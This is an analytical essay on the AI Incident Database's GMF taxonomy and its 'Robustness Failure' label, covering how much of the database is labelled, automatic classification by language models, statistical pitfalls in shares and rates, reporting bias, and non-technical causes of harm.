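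Pittaras and McGregor hoped that researchers would collect every incident with the same failure cause to learn which uses and methods it tends to occur in, as a starting point for work on prevention. There is little sign that anyone has done this so far. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list large analyses of incident databases that examine harms, developers' assumptions about risk and companies' accountability, but mention none that uses GMF causes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which proposes a separate collection for failures of AI agents, treats GMF as an optional and partial source on causes. There appears to be no published study of "Robustness Failure" itself.

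*Lessons for Editors* counted 188 incidents with GMF labels. The next year, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) overlooked these labels in *From Incidents to Insights*, reporting that none of the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 had speculative labels from experts. The mistake is understandable, because the data they describe consisted of a table of incidents and a table of reports, with no table of classifications.

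### How much of the database has GMF labels

Those 188 incidents were about a quarter of the database, which held just over 750 at the time. Neither the taxonomy's page nor later papers seem to give a newer count of labelled incidents. By May 2026 the database had grown to at least 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* page. If annotators had labelled no more incidents since 2024, coverage would have fallen to about 12%. Keeping it at a quarter would have meant labelling roughly 210 more.

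Most of the labelled incidents are probably old. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on interrupting AI systems and the law, the median incident in the database dates from 2024. Few incidents from that year or later could have been among the 188. The most common goals on the taxonomy's page in July 2026 were autonomous driving and face recognition, and none of the top five involved generating images, voices or video. Systems made for those purposes now account for around half of reported incidents, by the MIT AI Incident Tracker's count.

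However, annotators may have skipped generated media on purpose. Software that produces a convincing deepfake has usually done what its user wanted, and *Lessons for Editors* notes that annotators need not apply GMF to harm that involved no technical failure. The taxonomy's page doesn't show when annotators last added a label, so it is unclear whether they are still labelling incidents. Readers can find out which years the labels cover by downloading the database and sorting the labelled incidents by date.

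In September 2026, the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* still included GMF among its applied taxonomies. That page makes contributors responsible for their own taxonomies but requires "sufficient quality and completeness". The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy*, dated 30 May 2025, is more specific. It may be only a draft, because it appears on a test copy of the site and the live site's menus don't link to it.

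The policy applies to new taxonomies. Their categories should fit the database's incidents without duplicating an existing scheme or blaming the parties involved. Contributors should have relevant expertise, document how they developed the categories and define them clearly enough to settle disputes. The policy also covers licensing and machine-readable formats. It gives preference to organisations that will keep labelling new incidents, and to taxonomies that already cover all the incidents they apply to.

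GMF would do well on documenting its method, which Pittaras and McGregor published. It would do worse on definitions, at least for "Robustness Failure", which has no public description. Its coverage is harder to judge because nobody has counted how many incidents involve a technical failing.

### MIT's automatic labels

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label every incident, so the shortage of annotators doesn't limit it. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version. In response to one request, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet summarized the reports and assigned risk categories. In response to another, it rated the severity of each harm. The program also stored a short justification for every decision. If the categories change, the model can relabel the whole database, which volunteers could hardly do.

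Early spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a later, more careful test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents, using only the reports, then discussed their disagreements and reached a consensus. The MIT team gave the same incidents to eight language models and compared each model's answers with that consensus.

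The results were encouraging, but the sample had only ten incidents. On MIT's subdomains, which include 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", some models matched the consensus less often than the reviewers had matched each other. The gap was about ten percentage points, or one incident.

The comparison also favours the models. Suppose that each reviewer, working alone, picks the right category 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Both will be right on 64% of incidents and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68% if they always make the same mistake when both are wrong, and on fewer otherwise. A model that is right 70% of the time is less accurate than either reviewer, but it would match a correct consensus more often than the reviewers match each other.

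Agreement between classifiers also doesn't guarantee accuracy. For *The Law of Stop*, two language models classified incidents from the database. The author then re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, choosing harder and more serious cases, and changed the classification of five.

MIT's labels can't replace GMF's. MIT's causal taxonomy records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it happened before or after release. It has no category for a technical cause such as a limited dataset. Subdomain 7.3 comes closer, but it doesn't separate robustness from capability.

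### A smaller share of a larger total

In the MIT AI Incident Tracker, the proportion of incidents attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. AI systems may well have become more reliable, but the decline is poor evidence of it, because the proportion also depends on how many other incidents people report.

A hypothetical database gains 100 incidents in 2021, 40 of them under lack of capability or robustness, and 400 in 2025, 80 of them in that category. The category's share halves, from 40% to 20%, while the number of incidents in it doubles.

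Something similar could have happened in the real database. Over the same years, the MIT AI Incident Tracker found a clear rise in the share of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the share of intentional harm rose every year. One version of the tracker's overview listed 329 of 426 incidents involving malicious actors under fraud and scams. Each of those incidents lowers the share of all other kinds of incident.

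Shares also vary with the collection. In *RiskNet* (2026), another dataset built from news stories and using similar categories, lack of capability or robustness is the largest subdomain, at 19.78%, and fraud accounts for 11.75%. In the AI Incident Database, the tracker found more incidents involving malicious actors than involving safety failures and limitations. Both collections cover the same world, so at least some of the difference must come from how people gathered and classified the incidents.

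Comparing numbers instead of shares would avoid the effect of rising fraud, but it would still not show whether systems had become more robust. The number of recorded failures can rise because more people use AI or more journalists write about it.

### Missing technical detail

Richards and colleagues accept the common criticism that the database's news stories rarely contain enough technical detail for a developer to avoid repeating a mistake. Exceptions usually involve an official investigation. For example, one researcher was able to identify 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death in a self-driving car crash because regulators had published detailed findings.

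A court case can have the same effect. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes an algorithm that set home-care hours for disabled people in Arkansas. Many people's hours fell drastically although their health had not changed. A lawsuit forced the state agency and the software's supplier to inspect the program, and they found errors in how it handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. The errors had led to wrong calculations for more than 19% of recipients. Before the lawsuit, an annotator could reasonably have guessed that the algorithm was designed for a different group of patients and marked "Robustness Failure" as "potential". The evidence from the case points instead to mistakes in the calculation itself.

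The database's editors have tried to get more detail by tagging official responses from companies. Richards and colleagues examined 163 reports with this tag and found that 97% did not meet the editors' own definition of a response. They found little information in the genuine responses, which included Knightscope's published report on its robot's collision with a child in Palo Alto, and nothing about what the company had learned or would do differently.

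Investigators in aviation and road transport can get much more information than reporters can. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes the results of long investigations by specialist teams. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has examined crashes involving driver-assistance software. Hoffmann reports that in many of these crashes, the software handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact, a detail that a reporter at the scene could not have measured.

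For AI systems more generally, Sidhu and colleagues write that an investigator would want records including logs of what users and AI agents did, changes to the system's task or permissions, and documents showing who approved its design and safeguards. The European Commission's draft reporting template also includes a product's serial or batch number and its software and firmware versions. Version numbers alone would help an investigator check whether a software update caused the Tesla braking complaints. For a robustness failure, an investigator would also want test results from before the conditions changed.

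New laws may produce some of this evidence. The EU AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, and California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But these reports go to authorities, so the database's annotators can use them only if the authorities or companies publish them. The EU's definition of a serious incident also excludes near misses, which the AI Incident Database collects.

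Even a company may not know what happened. *Lessons for Editors* points out that customers can modify a system after buying it, and that logs may be incomplete, corrupted or deliberately destroyed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which 38.3% of incidents were reported by people rather than by automatic monitoring. Mandatory reporting would narrow the gap between AI and aviation but probably not close it.

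### Which incidents people report

The incidents in the database are not a random sample of AI failures. Richards and colleagues note that journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories. The reports are also almost all in English. Most submitters have sent one report, but a few people, mostly current or former editors, have each sent hundreds. Atherton told TIME that all the world's reporting covers only "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI.

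For robustness failures, this probably favours conspicuous or funny incidents. A robot that falls into a fountain gets 29 reports, while a warehouse scanner that misreads labels after the lighting changes gets none, even if this happens every day in hundreds of warehouses.

Hoffmann partly addressed the problem by drawing 200 incidents from the database at random and reclassifying them. AI failure was the most common mechanism of harm, with 89 incidents. A random sample gives a better estimate for the database than incidents that annotators happened to choose, but it still has all the biases of press coverage.

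*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that a database's count is likely to be a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, even if it counts some incidents twice, because people report so few AI harms. This reasoning works for wrongful arrests or car crashes, because a reader can usually tell that one took place. It works less well for "Robustness Failure", because an annotator may have chosen the wrong cause, so the number of incidents with the label could exceed the number of actual robustness failures among them.

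### Counts without rates

Readers can't calculate failure rates from the database alone, because it gives only a rough count of failures and doesn't record how much people used each system. For example, one company's delivery robots might have ten reported failures in a million kilometres, and another's might have two in 50,000. Counting incidents would make the first company look worse, but the second has the higher failure rate, at 40 per million kilometres against 10.

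*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists insurance among the possible uses of incident information, but an insurer setting a premium would need the rate, which requires figures on use from another source. Researchers who count incidents can avoid implying that they have a rate. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, defines "prevalence" as frequency among its reported incidents, not among all children's interactions with AI.

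A single well-documented case is enough to show that a type of failure is possible, and a product team can add it to its tests. The team would need better data on how often that failure happens to decide how much of its budget to spend on preventing it.

### When one record supports several causes

The fountain incident had several plausible technical causes, and more detailed reports would not always narrow an incident down to one cause. Hoffmann classifies incidents by six mechanisms, including AI failure, attacks and failures of human oversight, and an incident can involve several of them. Even with these broad categories, Hoffmann couldn't tell in 48 of the 200 sampled incidents whether someone had misused an ordinary AI system or built one to do harm.

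*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* deals with this by giving each incident one primary failure mode, the one that contributed most directly. The counts then add up to the number of incidents, which makes them easier to compare, but a cause that is often secondary would barely appear in the totals. GMF's multiple labels keep that information, although the counts overlap. GMF's approach seems better for a robustness failure that begins with a limited dataset, because an engineer would want to know about both.

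Proving a cause also means showing what would have happened without it. *Lessons for Editors* says this is sometimes impossible to know, but argues that aviation and cybersecurity investigators have managed to work with similar uncertainty. An investigator can sometimes run the system again with the suspected cause removed, which annotators cannot do.

### Causes outside the software

As with the mistranslated Facebook post, a technical label can be correct and still leave out the main reason for the harm. Hoffmann describes a voice-recognition program that the testing organisation ETS used to catch people who had paid someone else to take their English test. It flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree to invalidate a result, yet reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government used the results to cancel visas.

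An annotator could reasonably mark "Generalization Failure" here, or "Robustness Failure" if there were evidence that the program had worked on other recordings. Better voice recognition would have helped, but a manager who noticed that the program flagged almost everybody as a suspect could also have stopped using it on the first day. An engineer guided by the label would examine the program and overlook the review process that failed to catch an obvious problem.

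Other systems do harm while working as intended. Starbucks used software to match employees' shifts to expected customer numbers, and workers got irregular hours at short notice. No technical-failure label fits that case well. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that problems with how people used the systems caused most of the 499 reported incidents it examined, and called for more attention to non-technical prevention.

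GMF's defenders can reply that it was meant to cover only technical causes, and Sidhu and colleagues think that using several taxonomies together may be an advantage. These points are a fair defence of the taxonomy, but they don't help a reader who filters by "Robustness Failure" and checks nothing else.

News reports are better evidence of how people and institutions reacted, which Richards and colleagues used them to study. In about 45% of the 962 incidents, the organisation that developed the system had also deployed it, which made it easy to identify who was responsible. Yet these incidents made up only 33% of the 48 incidents with tagged responses. Incidents in which both the developer and the deployer were unknown, mostly deepfakes, were 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with responses. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, for example, the reactions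 came from parents, the school, police and legislators.

The difference between 33% and 45% could easily be chance, since among only 48 incidents it means about 16 where one would expect 22. The figure for unknown developers is much less likely to be chance, at about 14 incidents where one would expect four or five. But editors had often tagged the reactions of victims and officials as responses, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the people who made the deepfakes were more willing to answer for them.
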